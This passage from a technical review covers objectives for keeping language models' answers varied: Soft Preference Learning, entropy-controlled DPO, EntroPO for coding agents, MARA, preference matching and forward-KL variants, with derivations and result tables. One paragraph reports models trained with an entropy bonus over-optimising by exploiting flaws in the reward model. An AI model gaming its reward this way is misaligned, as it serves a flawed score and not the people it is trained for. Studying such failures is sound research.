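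The researchers also fine-tuned the models on accepted human solutions to programming exercises. All four moved closer to the human level of variety, whether they started below or above it.

Training can correct errors in either direction because the model's collision probability must approach the human one as the model's distribution approaches the human distribution. The paper proves that the gap between the two probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. In the income-inequality survey, where two people agree with probability 0.375, a divergence of 0.01 would keep the model's collision probability between 0.275 and 0.475.

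This remedy depends on a representative sample of answers. Surveys and programming sites provide many answers to the same question, but most assistant prompts have only a few written answers or a set of preference pairs. The collision ratio also doesn't measure whether the model has kept its other skills, so a developer needs to rerun general tests after fine-tuning.

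## Soft Preference Learning: separate weights for variety and for closeness to the reference model

A developer who has preference pairs, but no large sample of human answers to each prompt, has to change the preference objective itself. Slocum and colleagues presented a way to do this, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), at ICLR 2025. RLHF and DPO give the same weight, β, to both parts of the KL penalty, entropy and cross-entropy, while SPL gives entropy its own weight, α.

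### The objective and its optimum

The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) + α · (entropy of π) − β · (cross-entropy of π with π_ref).

A higher α rewards the model more for spreading its probability over many answers. A higher β penalizes it more for answers that the reference model would rarely give. When α = β, the two terms add up to the ordinary KL penalty.

Writing both terms as averages over the model's own answers turns the objective for one prompt into

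average of [ r(y) − α ln π(y) + β ln π_ref(y) ].

Taking out a factor of −α and moving the other terms inside the logarithm gives

−α · average of ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α) ) ).

As with the ordinary KL penalty, dividing the quantities in the inner brackets by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α) / Z.

The objective then equals α ln Z − α · KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π = π*.

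The appendix to the SPL paper arrives at this formula, but some intermediate lines contain sign errors. It writes the cross-entropy penalty as −β times the average of ln π_ref, when it should be +β times that average. If the error were carried through, the exponent would be −β/α, and the model would favour answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same optimum with the correct signs.

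If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and a share p of them prefers an answer, the trained model gives that answer with probability proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α). So α alone determines how much training exaggerates a majority preference, and the ratio β/α determines how strongly the reference model's probabilities influence the result.

The separation helps most when the raters and the reference model disagree, as in the earlier case where 80% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives A only 1% of the time. DPO gave A far too rarely at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, SPL gives odds of 4 × (1/99)^0.1, or about 2.5 to 1, so A makes up 72% of the answers. Slocum and colleagues say that α = 1 recovers proportional representation, in which each answer's probability equals the share of people who prefer it. This is exact only if the reference model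 gives the answers equal probability or β is zero; otherwise, the shares shift towards the reference model's probabilities.

### The training loss

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r̂(x, y) = α ln π(y | x) − β ln π_ref(y | x) + constant.

As in DPO, the constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss compares two answers, which leaves this loss for one pair:

loss = −ln σ( α ln( π(chosen) / π(rejected) ) − β ln( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ) ).

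When α = β, the logarithms combine into the DPO margin, so a developer with working DPO code only has to change the coefficient on the trained model's log-probabilities.

That small change alters training from the first step. A DPO model starts by predicting that half of raters will prefer each answer. In SPL, the margin starts at (α − β) · ln( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ), which is usually not zero. If α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and the chosen answer's log-probability under the reference model is 40 lower than the rejected one's, the margin starts at −4. The predicted share of raters who prefer the chosen answer is then 2%, and the pair gets a weight of 0.98. If the chosen answer's log-probability is 40 higher instead, the weight is only 0.02.

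SPL therefore learns mostly from pairs in which raters chose something the reference model seldom writes, which pushes the model towards more variety. But a gap of 40 can arise just because one answer is 50 tokens longer than the other. Some of the extra weight goes to length, so a developer should check whether the trained model's answers have grown longer.

### Four answers to a survey question

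The table applies the formula to the earlier survey on income inequality, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all four answers equal probability. Global temperature is the ratio α/β. The bottom row matches the shares in the survey.

| α | Global temperature | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 1 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 0.000004% |
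| 0.2 | 2 | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 88% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Doubling the global temperature from 1 to 2 makes "education" more than 150 times as common, but it still appears only once in about 160 answers. At a temperature of 2, someone who asked 16 times would have a 12% chance of seeing at least one of the three minority answers. At a temperature of 4, the chance would be 86%.

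Doubling the weight on variety has a much larger effect when the preference is slight. If 55% of raters prefer A and 45% prefer B, A's share of the answers falls from 88% to 73%. If raters have no preference and the reference model splits 90/10, the trained model splits 75/25. Few raters are likely to care what a fictional doctor is called, which may be why a global temperature of 2 was enough to replace Dr. Amelia with Dr. Alanna and Dr. Emma Hughes.

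Global temperatures are not comparable between models trained with different values of β. At β = 0.01, a global temperature of 2 means α = 0.02, and the model would answer "minimum wage" practically every time. Reducing that to 88% of the time would take a global temperature of 40.

### Global temperature and token temperature

For a given β, the SPL optimum is the DPO optimum with every answer's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Token temperature does the same to each next-token distribution, so it rescales at every step. Rescaling at every step can change which answer is most probable.

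Suppose a model writes a story in two steps, first an opening and then an ending. It starts with opening X 40% of the time, and X has only one possible ending. It starts with opening Y the other 60% of the time. After Y, it writes a usual ending 70% of the time and each of three unusual endings 10% of the time.

| Story | Original | Token temperature 2 | Global temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y with the usual ending | 42% | 26% | 32% |
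| X with its only ending | 40% | 45% | 31% |
| Y with an unusual ending (each of three) | 6% | 10% | 12% |

Token temperature makes X the most common story. X has only one continuation, so rescaling doesn't change that continuation's probability, but it does shift probability from Y's usual ending to the three alternatives. Global temperature rescales the probabilities of whole stories. Raising them all to the same positive power cannot change their order, so Y with its usual ending remains the most common story.

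Slocum and colleagues consider this an important advantage because the answer that most raters prefer remains the most likely one. But it does not guarantee readable text, because thousands of worse answers can together take most of the probability even when the best answer is the most likely single one.

### What a high α costs

The exponent β/α flattens everything the reference model has learned, including its tendency to write fluent text. Suppose the reference model gives a fluent answer 91% of the time and each of 100 flawed versions about 0.09% of the time, and that 95% of raters prefer the fluent answer to any flawed one. With β = 0.1, flawed versions make up about one answer in a million at α = 0.2, 1% at α = 0.4 and 73% at α = 1. At α = 1 the model represents the raters proportionally, but each of the 100 flawed versions gets a small share, and together these shares add up to 73%.

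Global temperature is sometimes no better than token temperature. If the next-token probabilities are the same at every step regardless of the preceding text, as in the earlier example of a 200-token story with a 0.5% error rate, flattening the whole story gives the same distribution as flattening each token. At a temperature of 1.5, only 0.6% of the stories would be free of errors with either method. In real text the probabilities do depend on the preceding text, but the example shows that the formula alone cannot explain why SPL's text is more coherent.

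Slocum and colleagues trained models at global temperatures up to 11 and report that none of them wrote mostly nonsense. The models probably would have done so if they had reached the optimum, because at a global temperature of 11, a token with a probability of one in a million gets more than a quarter of the weight of a token with a probability of 90%. A thousand such unlikely tokens would together far outweigh the likely one unless the reward heavily penalized each of them. Training probably stopped far short of the optimum. It started from a fluent model, and the loss compares only the answers in the preference pairs, which are mostly fluent, so nothing specifically pushed the model towards strings of random tokens.

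If so, a global temperature describes the target of training, not how much flatter the finished model's distribution is. The same ratio could give a different result with a higher learning rate or a longer run, so a developer should judge an SPL model by its measured diversity.

### The chat experiment

Slocum and colleagues tested SPL on general conversation with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps of eight pairs each, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They kept β at 0.1 and used global temperatures of 1 (ordinary DPO), 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 4 and 11.

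For comparison, they sampled the DPO model at token temperatures up to 1.5 without truncation. With truncation, they used temperatures up to 4 for min-p (fraction 0.1), 1.7 for top-p (0.9), and 2.5 for top-k (180 tokens). Above these temperatures, the text was nearly always incoherent.

They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures, which made nine comparisons.

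| Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Win rate on Arena-Hard against an older GPT-4 model, with GPT-4o mini as judge | Embedding distance |
| Average score from a separate reward model | Logical disagreement, rated by GPT-4o mini |
| Cross-entropy with the reference model (lower is better) | Variety of content, rated by GPT-4o mini |

SPL had a better trade-off than plain temperature scaling in all nine comparisons, and in six it also beat every truncation method. In the other three, at least one truncated sampler matched or beat SPL on part of the curve, and the paper describes min-p as a competitive baseline. For a developer who already has a DPO model, the most relevant comparison is with min-p at a raised temperature, because it requires no further training.

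The nine comparisons reuse the same models and six measures, so they are not independent, and a fault in one measure would affect three of them. Cross-entropy is also a doubtful measure of quality because it penalises good but unusual stories as well as garbled text. The reward model started from the same Mistral model and was trained on the same dataset as the models it scored, so it may share their blind spots.

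Language models or other automatic measures, not people, scored the answers. The experiment also didn't test a prompt that asks for several answers, which is now the obvious alternative for short creative tasks. The model dates from 2023 and, like those in the paper's tests on mathematics, calibration and political opinions, is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One laboratory ran all the tests, and it trained the models with LoRA. Training all of a model's parameters could bring it closer to the theoretical optimum, which might make its text less fluent at a high α.

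### A second group with the same loss

The closest thing to a replication is *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Omura, Fujita and Kataoka wanted the opposite effect, a sharper model distribution, and arrived at the same loss. Their α is the ratio that Slocum and colleagues write as α/β, so a value below 1 means less entropy than DPO.

They trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with β = 0.01 and three random seeds for each setting. The table shows entropy per token, the score for distinct two-word sequences, and first-attempt accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and instructions with checkable rules (IFEval).

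| Global temperature | Entropy | Distinct two-word runs | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 28.7% | 27.8% | 59.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.59 | 28.8% | 29.6% | 60.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 27.8% | 30.7% | 60.2% |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 0.63 | 26.4% | 28.8% | 59.6% |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.65 | – | – | – |
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 0.69 | – | – | – |

Entropy and lexical diversity rose at every step, which confirms in a second group's experiments that the ratio controls variety. This held even at α = 0.012 and below, where the formula predicts almost complete collapse onto majority answers, so these models too were probably far from their optimum.

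Accuracy was highest slightly below a global temperature of 1, although the differences on GSM8K were within the margin of error. In a second experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a global temperature of 0.95 lowered the HumanEval score from 2.7% to 0.7%, so lowering the temperature slightly does not consistently help.

Omura and colleagues also tested whether a smaller β would have the same effect as a smaller ratio. DPO with β = 0.009 gave entropy the same weight as their best-performing setting but also lowered the cross-entropy weight. It scored 25.1% on GSM8K and 26.4% on HumanEval, below ordinary DPO on both. Separate weights therefore seem to have an effect that tuning β cannot reproduce.

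When models made many attempts at each problem, the best ratio depended on the task. On HumanEval, a global temperature of 1.1 beat DPO with more than 100 samples. On GSM8K, values below 1 generally did better. Omura and colleagues suggest the tasks differ because a program can be written correctly in many ways, while a math problem has one answer. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that ratios above 1 helped on the hardest GSM8K problems.

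Another of their results goes against SPL's main claim. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, they adjusted each model's token temperature to compare models at equal accuracy. Models trained at a lower global temperature then had more entropy, so training for sharpness and then adding randomness gave the better trade-off between accuracy and entropy. MMLU-Pro questions have one correct answer, so the entropy may only reflect varied phrasing or mistakes. The result doesn't overturn the chat experiment, but SPL may not beat token temperature on every kind of task.

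### Coding agents

With EntroPO, Yu and colleagues extended the objective to software agents, which take many steps to fix a bug in a program. A chosen example is a whole sequence of steps whose final code passes the tests, and a rejected one is a sequence whose final code fails. They set α to 0.11 and β to 0.1, which gives a global temperature of 1.1. They trained four models with 4 to 106 billion parameters, and their results are the main evidence that the idea works on models larger and newer than Mistral 7B.

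On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 43.8% after SFT and 49.8% after training with the DPO-style loss. With 16 attempts and a procedure for choosing the best one, it solved 57.7%. The 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air gained less, solving 51.5%, 52.5% and 57.5% at the same three stages. Yu and colleagues trained it in a compressed form, which they think explains the smaller gain.

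Those gains include the effect of preference training itself, so a fairer control is a multi-step version of DPO without the extra entropy. EntroPO beat this control on the 30-billion-parameter model, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. A comparison model without the extra entropy never matched EntroPO at any token temperature from 0.5 to 1.8, and it got worse above 0.9.

The visible effect is surprising because the change in the ratio is so small. If two correct solutions have equal rewards and the reference model splits 90/10 between them, a global temperature of 1.1 changes the optimal split only to 88/12. EntroPO also beat the control with a single attempt, where variety between attempts cannot help.

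The way the loss weights pairs may explain this. An agent's record can run to thousands of tokens, so two records may easily differ by 200 in log-probability. Multiplying that by α − β, or 0.01, gives a starting margin of 2 in either direction. Pairs in which the chosen answer is the less likely one then start with about seven times the weight of pairs in which it is the more likely one. So a ratio that hardly matters for one-word answers can change training on long ones considerably. Yu and colleagues found that performance was steady over a reasonable range of ratios and dropped only at very large values. They attribute the drop to vanishing updates.

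### Entropy in reinforcement learning

All these experiments train on fixed pairs with a DPO-style loss. The SPL objective can also guide reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers throughout training, but the evidence on entropy bonuses in that setting is discouraging.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested reward plus an entropy bonus with no reference model, which is equivalent to SPL with β = 0. Models of several sizes often over-optimised, exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of improving. Higher entropy coincided with the start of over-optimisation and did not prevent it. Methods with a KL constraint stayed stable. These results favour keeping β above zero in SPL's reinforcement learning form, though the experiment did not test an entropy bonus and a reference-model term together.

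*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in pilot runs with GRPO. The model's behaviour degraded within about 70 steps when the loss included an entropy term, and the researchers changed the rewards instead. They also cite earlier work in which a small entropy weight did not help and a large one made entropy explode. Slocum and colleagues note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than their α, so settings may not transfer between the two.

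### Choosing α

No formula gives the right α, because it depends on the task, the data and how long training runs. A developer can find a workable value with a sweep:

1. Train an ordinary DPO model and sample it at token temperatures on both sides of 1. Omura and colleagues suggest this as a cheap first test. If the score that matters improves at lower temperatures, the task rewards precision, and a global temperature above 1 will probably hurt. If the score falls, try values above 1.
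2. Keep β fixed and train one model at each of several global temperatures, such as 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4. Start each from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same pairs and number of steps. The reference model's probabilities for the pairs do not depend on α, so compute them once and reuse them.
3. Plot every model's quality against its diversity on held-out prompts, beside the results of the DPO model with min-p at several temperatures and with a prompt that asks for several answers.
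4. Decide on the lowest acceptable quality and take the most varied model that meets it. Read some of its answers too, since an average score can hide a character who appears from nowhere.
5. Adjust the token temperature of the chosen model. Omura and colleagues found that the best token temperature changes with the ratio.

Published settings can serve as starting points. Slocum and colleagues used global temperatures of 1.1 and 1.2 for mathematics and 2 for the doctor stories, all at β = 0.1. Yu and colleagues used 1.1 for agents. Proportional answers to the survey would require a global temperature of 10, but Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best somewhere between DPO and α = 1, because quality fell as α approached 1.

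The sweep requires one training run per value, whereas a user can change token temperature with every request. A trained model also applies the same α to every prompt, including those with a single right answer. A modest α does little harm on those prompts if raters agree. When 99% of raters prefer the correct answer and the reference model is neutral, the optimal model answers incorrectly about once in 100,000 times at α = 0.4, but once in 100 at α = 1. A developer who wants a high α for stories and a low one for facts could train a separate LoRA add-on for each and switch between them.

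*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proposes a different objective, maximising entropy subject to a constraint on quality. This builds step 4 into training because the developer specifies the quality to keep instead of a weight on entropy.

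## Other changes to the training objective

Soft Preference Learning (SPL) weakens the biases a model inherits from the reference model but doesn't remove them. Suppose answers A and B are equally good and the reference model gives A nine times as often as B. The optimal policy under RLHF or DPO keeps that 90/10 split whatever the value of β. SPL at a global temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which turns 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, or 75/25. It would reach 50/50 only if β were zero. Several other objectives target 50/50 directly. They differ in how they treat answers of unequal quality and how they keep the text readable.

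### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, worked out which objective makes a model's probabilities equal the preference shares. They added to each answer's reward r a term R(π) that depends only on the probability π that the model gives the answer. At the optimum, every answer then satisfies

r + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant,

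where R′ is the rate at which R changes with π. The probabilities match the preference shares if r = ln π plus a constant. Substituting this for r leaves an equation for R, with the solution

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ have the same average for every model, so they don't affect training. The average of −ln π is the entropy. The objective is therefore average reward plus entropy with a weight of 1, and the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r.

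This is SPL with α = 1 and β = 0. The reference model drops out of the formula, so the result in the 9-to-1 example is 50/50. In the income-inequality survey, it is 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, even if the reference model strongly favours one answer.

The objective failed on real text. After this training, the small model OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step, so the model was writing nonsense. Llama-2-7B did much better, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 after ordinary RLHF.

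Xiao and colleagues suspect that the large number of possible answers is the cause. Suppose every answer is two tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so there are 2.5 billion possible answers. One answer is good, and the reward model scores each of the others 15 points lower. The good answer would be 3.3 million times as likely as any other single answer, but the others together would still have 99.9% of the probability.

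The conditional version restores the reference model only for improbable text. If an answer's probability under the reference model is at least some threshold c, it gets the pure entropy term, −ln π. Otherwise, it gets the ordinary KL term, −ln(π/π_ref). In the 9-to-1 example, the result depends on the value of c.

| Threshold c | Answers that get the pure entropy term | Target split |
|---|---|---|
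| 0.1 or lower | A and B | 50/50 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.9 | A only | 91/9 |
| Above 0.9 | Neither | 90/10 |

The method protects a minority answer only if the reference model already writes it often enough. Xiao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2 has a total probability of about 10^−70, so these thresholds make sense only for single tokens. The proof is about whole answers, so it would not fully cover a threshold on tokens.

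"Diverse preference learning for capability and alignment in language models" trains both models on HH-RLHF with reinforcement learning. It then samples two answers to each test prompt and compares the model's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's predicted preference. The score is the KL divergence between the two, so zero means a perfect match. For each model, the table shows the setting that reduced the mismatch most compared with ordinary RLHF at the same reward scale.

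| Model and training | Mismatch | Length in tokens | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching, c = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 | 5.64 |
| OPT-1.3B, RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 | 6.81 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching, c = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 | 7.08 |

Mismatch fell by 29% and 41% but remained large. A model would score 1.57 if it always chose an answer that only 21% of people prefer. Long answers make a close match difficult because a few extra tokens can change an answer's probability by a factor of thousands. Xiao and colleagues found that when they sampled two answers, the reference model usually gave one nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preference was more even.

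The method also lowered entropy, the quantity it rewards, at all 18 settings tested. Longer answers may explain this. The reported entropies are too small for whole answers, so they are probably averages per token. Multiplying them by answer length gives a total entropy of about 200 for the matched Llama model and 113 for the RLHF model. Training could therefore increase total entropy by making answers longer, even while each token became more predictable. A developer who adds any entropy bonus to whole answers should check for this.

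Setting the weight to 1 also doesn't remove the need for tuning. Xiao and colleagues divided the rewards by 0.1, 0.5 or 1 before training. Dividing by 0.1 raises the preference shares to the tenth power. The OPT results in the table use 0.1, so the training target for those models exaggerates the majority preference as much as RLHF does at β = 0.1.

Both models in this earlier work generated text, so Slocum and colleagues aren't quite right that it has no experiments in a generative setting. But nobody measured how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning. SPL's practical additions are a reference term that applies to every answer and a loss that needs only preference pairs. Xiao and colleagues had listed a DPO-style version as future work.

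### A minimum quality instead of an entropy weight

In *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, training maximises entropy while keeping quality at or above a minimum. If quality is measured by average reward, the optimum for one prompt gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(μr), where r is the answer's reward and μ is the smallest number for which the average reward meets the minimum. This is the preference-matching formula with an entropy weight of 1/μ instead of 1.

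Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, and the rewards are 1.39 for A and 0 for B. A minimum average reward of 1.25 then leads to a 90/10 split, with μ at about 1.6. If A and B have equal rewards, every split has the same average reward, and 50/50 has the most entropy.

A minimum score is easier to interpret than α, but only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so a separate minimum for each prompt needs a baseline, such as the reference model's average score on that prompt. This simple form of the objective also has no reference term, so only the reward model excludes the billions of nonsensical answers.

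### Forward KL and other divergences

Another proposal keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference model but measures the distance differently. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPO, which replaces the KL penalty with another member of the f-divergence family. Each f-divergence is defined by a convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref. In the DPO loss, the implicit reward changes from β ln(π/π_ref) to β f′(π/π_ref), where f′ is the derivative of f. For forward KL, f is −ln and the implicit reward is −β π_ref/π.

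GX-Chen and colleagues give the optimum of reward maximisation with a forward KL penalty:

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Ordinary reverse KL lowers an answer's probability exponentially as its reward falls behind. Forward KL lowers it only in proportion to the distance from Λ. The table shows the effect at β = 0.1.

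| Case | B's share with reverse KL | B's share with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of raters prefer A; reference model 50/50 | 0.0001% | 3.5% |
| 99% of raters prefer A; reference model 50/50 | practically 0 | 1.1% |
| Equal rewards; reference model 90/10 | 10% | 10% |

Forward KL keeps far more of a minority answer, but it also keeps more of an answer that nearly everyone rejects. It does not correct tendencies inherited from the reference model, because π_ref still multiplies every probability. Xiao and colleagues show that f-divergences in general share this limitation.

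GX-Chen and colleagues show that training with a forward KL penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so the broad coverage usually associated with forward KL can't be assumed here. In their simulation with two high-reward regions, both forward and reverse KL kept both regions at some values of β.

In an appendix to the SPL paper, Slocum and colleagues compared SPL with f-DPO on the Mistral chat model. They tested f-DPO with reverse KL, forward KL and five divergences in between, all at β = 0.1. They stopped at forward KL because divergences beyond it produced incoherent text. None of the SPL settings they tried produced mostly nonsense. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have also neglected alternatives to reverse KL in RLVR.

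### Raising the reward of unlikely good answers

For the ordinary KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues calculate how much extra reward an unlikely answer needs to become as common as a likely one. Answers A and B are equally probable at the optimum if

r(B) − r(A) = β · ln( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ).

In the 9-to-1 example, B needs 0.22 more reward than A to become equally likely at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 it needs only 0.0022 more, and a slightly larger gap makes B far more likely than A. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 produces odds of about 10^43 to 1 in favor of the higher-reward answer. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus on its own is just as sensitive to reward gaps.

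They tested the condition in a simulation with two good regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and another with a reward of 1 but a lower probability under the reference model. The formula predicts that the more likely region changes at β = 0.13. The trained model switched from the lower-reward region to the higher-reward one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. Tuning β therefore mostly determines which region the model favours, and the two are equally likely at only one value.

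Their algorithm, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that every good answer meets the condition. It works on each batch of sampled answers:

1. Select the answers whose reward is at least a threshold τ.
2. Among these, take the answer z that the reference model finds most probable as the anchor.
3. Replace the reward of each selected answer y with r(z) + β ln( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ).
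4. Leave all other rewards unchanged and continue training as usual.

In the 9-to-1 example with rewards of 1 and β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or 1.22, which moves the target to 50/50. The calculation takes almost no extra compute, because training with a KL penalty already requires the reference model's probabilities.

For good answers, the −β ln π_ref(y) in MARA's new reward cancels the +β ln π_ref(y) from the KL penalty, leaving only an entropy bonus. Conditional preference matching also removes the reference model's influence from some answers, but it selects them by their probability under the reference model, whereas MARA selects them by reward. MARA therefore depends heavily on the reward. If a garbled answer scores above τ by mistake, nothing in the objective pulls the model back towards fluent text.

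MARA also treats all rewards above the threshold as equal. If all four answers to the income-inequality question pass, the target is 25% each. If only "minimum wage" passes, the model should give it almost every time. This suits tasks with several correct answers, but the target probabilities don't reflect how many people hold each view. The threshold τ can be a constant for a checkable task. With a reward model, GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch.

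In the simplest language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned the same reward if the format was correct. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

The standard optimum would have kept the base model's ratio, so the collapse is probably due partly to the course of training. One possible cause is the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which common answers get larger updates. Another is chance. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, calculate that GRPO preserves the ratio between correct answers on average, but nothing restores the ratio after a small batch randomly shifts it. The two analyses disagree about the average because they model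 the updates differently. Sinha and colleagues follow gradient ascent on the scores that determine the probabilities, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a geometry in which the extra probability factor cancels.

GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with one reward model and scored the test answers with another. RLOO in the table is another reinforcement learning algorithm, which MARA modifies here.

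| Training | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved test reward and lexical diversity, but it recovered none of the lost embedding diversity. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version's gain might be more than noise. In a drug design test, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the usual algorithm, while broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same. The evidence is therefore strongest for tasks with short answers whose quality a program can check.

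### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling corrects the advantage of common answers during training. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of answers, counts the share p̂(o) of the group that reached each outcome o, and replaces the reward with

r(o) / max( p̂(o), ε ),

where ε is a small number that limits the reward of very rare outcomes. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

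Suppose a group of ten answers contains nine copies of A and one of B, each with a reward of 1. Dividing each reward by the answer's share of the group gives 1.11 for each A and 10 for B. GRPO compares rewards with the group average, here 2, so the update makes B more likely and A less likely. With five copies of each, every scaled reward is 2, and the update no longer favours either answer. The target gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward, which is 50/50 in this example. Adding a KL penalty moves the result back towards 90/10.

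On the small grid, with an entropy bonus for every method, ordinary GRPO ended 0.028 from the target distribution and the scaled version ended 0.003 from it. On a four-dimensional grid, scaling reduced the distance only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. FlowRL, an existing method meant to match the distribution of rewards, did no better than GRPO on either grid. Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse, with equal or better performance, on molecule generation and on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid hypotheses.

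A target proportional to reward suits scores of 0 and 1 but not a Bradley–Terry reward model. Rewards of 1.39 for A and 0 for B would lead the model to give A every time, while rewards of 101.39 and 100 would lead to almost exactly 50/50, even though both pairs describe raters who prefer A 80% of the time. Using e^r as the reward would solve this, because e^1.39 and e^0 are in the ratio 4 to 1, which makes the target 80/20. Separately, partial credit can give mediocre outcomes most of the probability. If one excellent outcome earns 2 and 100 mediocre ones earn 0.1 each, the mediocre ones together get 83%.

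The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. Sixteen stories will all differ in wording, so each has a frequency of 1/16, and scaling multiplies every reward by 16. Grouping solutions to a mathematics problem by their final result would put classical and coordinate solutions together, so scaling would not encourage either method. A developer who wants varied stories or methods would need a classifier that groups answers by plot or approach.

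### Similar answers in different words

Entropy has the same limitation, because it counts two wordings of one idea as two different answers. Suppose a problem has two good methods, and a model can write up the first in 1,000 ways and the second in 10. An objective that spreads probability evenly over good answers would give the first method 99% of the probability. This affects preference matching and MARA, and also SPL at high global temperatures.

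Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore combine the entropy bonus with a penalty proportional to the average similarity k(y, y′) of two answers drawn from the model. If k is 1 for two answers that use the same method and 0 otherwise, a 90/10 split between methods has an average similarity of 0.82, and a 50/50 split has 0.50. The model can lower the penalty by using the less common method more often, but not by rewording a solution. They suggest applying the penalty only to correct answers, so that the model isn't rewarded for varied mistakes.

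Their main contribution is theoretical. They prove that, under idealised conditions, training with these terms converges to a single distribution in which every answer keeps some probability. This doesn't guarantee useful variety, which depends on the similarity measure and the weights. The penalty requires comparing every pair of answers in a batch, or 2,016 comparisons for 64 answers. If an embedding model measures similarity, its errors become part of the objective.

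The analysis also predicts that DPO evens out the probabilities of preferred answers, whereas the standard optimum keeps the 90/10 split when rewards are equal. This may be because the pressure on an answer in the analysis's formula depends only on the answer's current probability, not on the ratio of that probability to the reference model's. Still, a developer shouldn't count on DPO to remove such a split.

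### Comparison of the objectives

The table sets these methods beside SPL. The second column gives the target for two equally good answers that the reference model splits 90/10.

| Method | Target split | Extra cost and tuning | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPL | 75/25 at global temperature 2 | One training run per value of α | Chat and mathematics with 7B models; coding agents up to 106B | Quality falls at high α |
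| Conditional preference matching | 50/50 if both answers pass the threshold | Reinforcement learning; threshold and reward scale | Two models, scored against their own reward models | Longer answers with lower entropy per token |
| f-DPO with forward KL | 90/10 | Choice of divergence and β | A baseline on one 7B chat model in the SPL paper | Inherited habits remain; divergences beyond forward KL gave incoherent text |
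| MARA | 50/50 | Almost no computation; reward threshold | Picking 1 or 2, chat with a 1.7B model, molecules | No gain in embedding diversity on chat |
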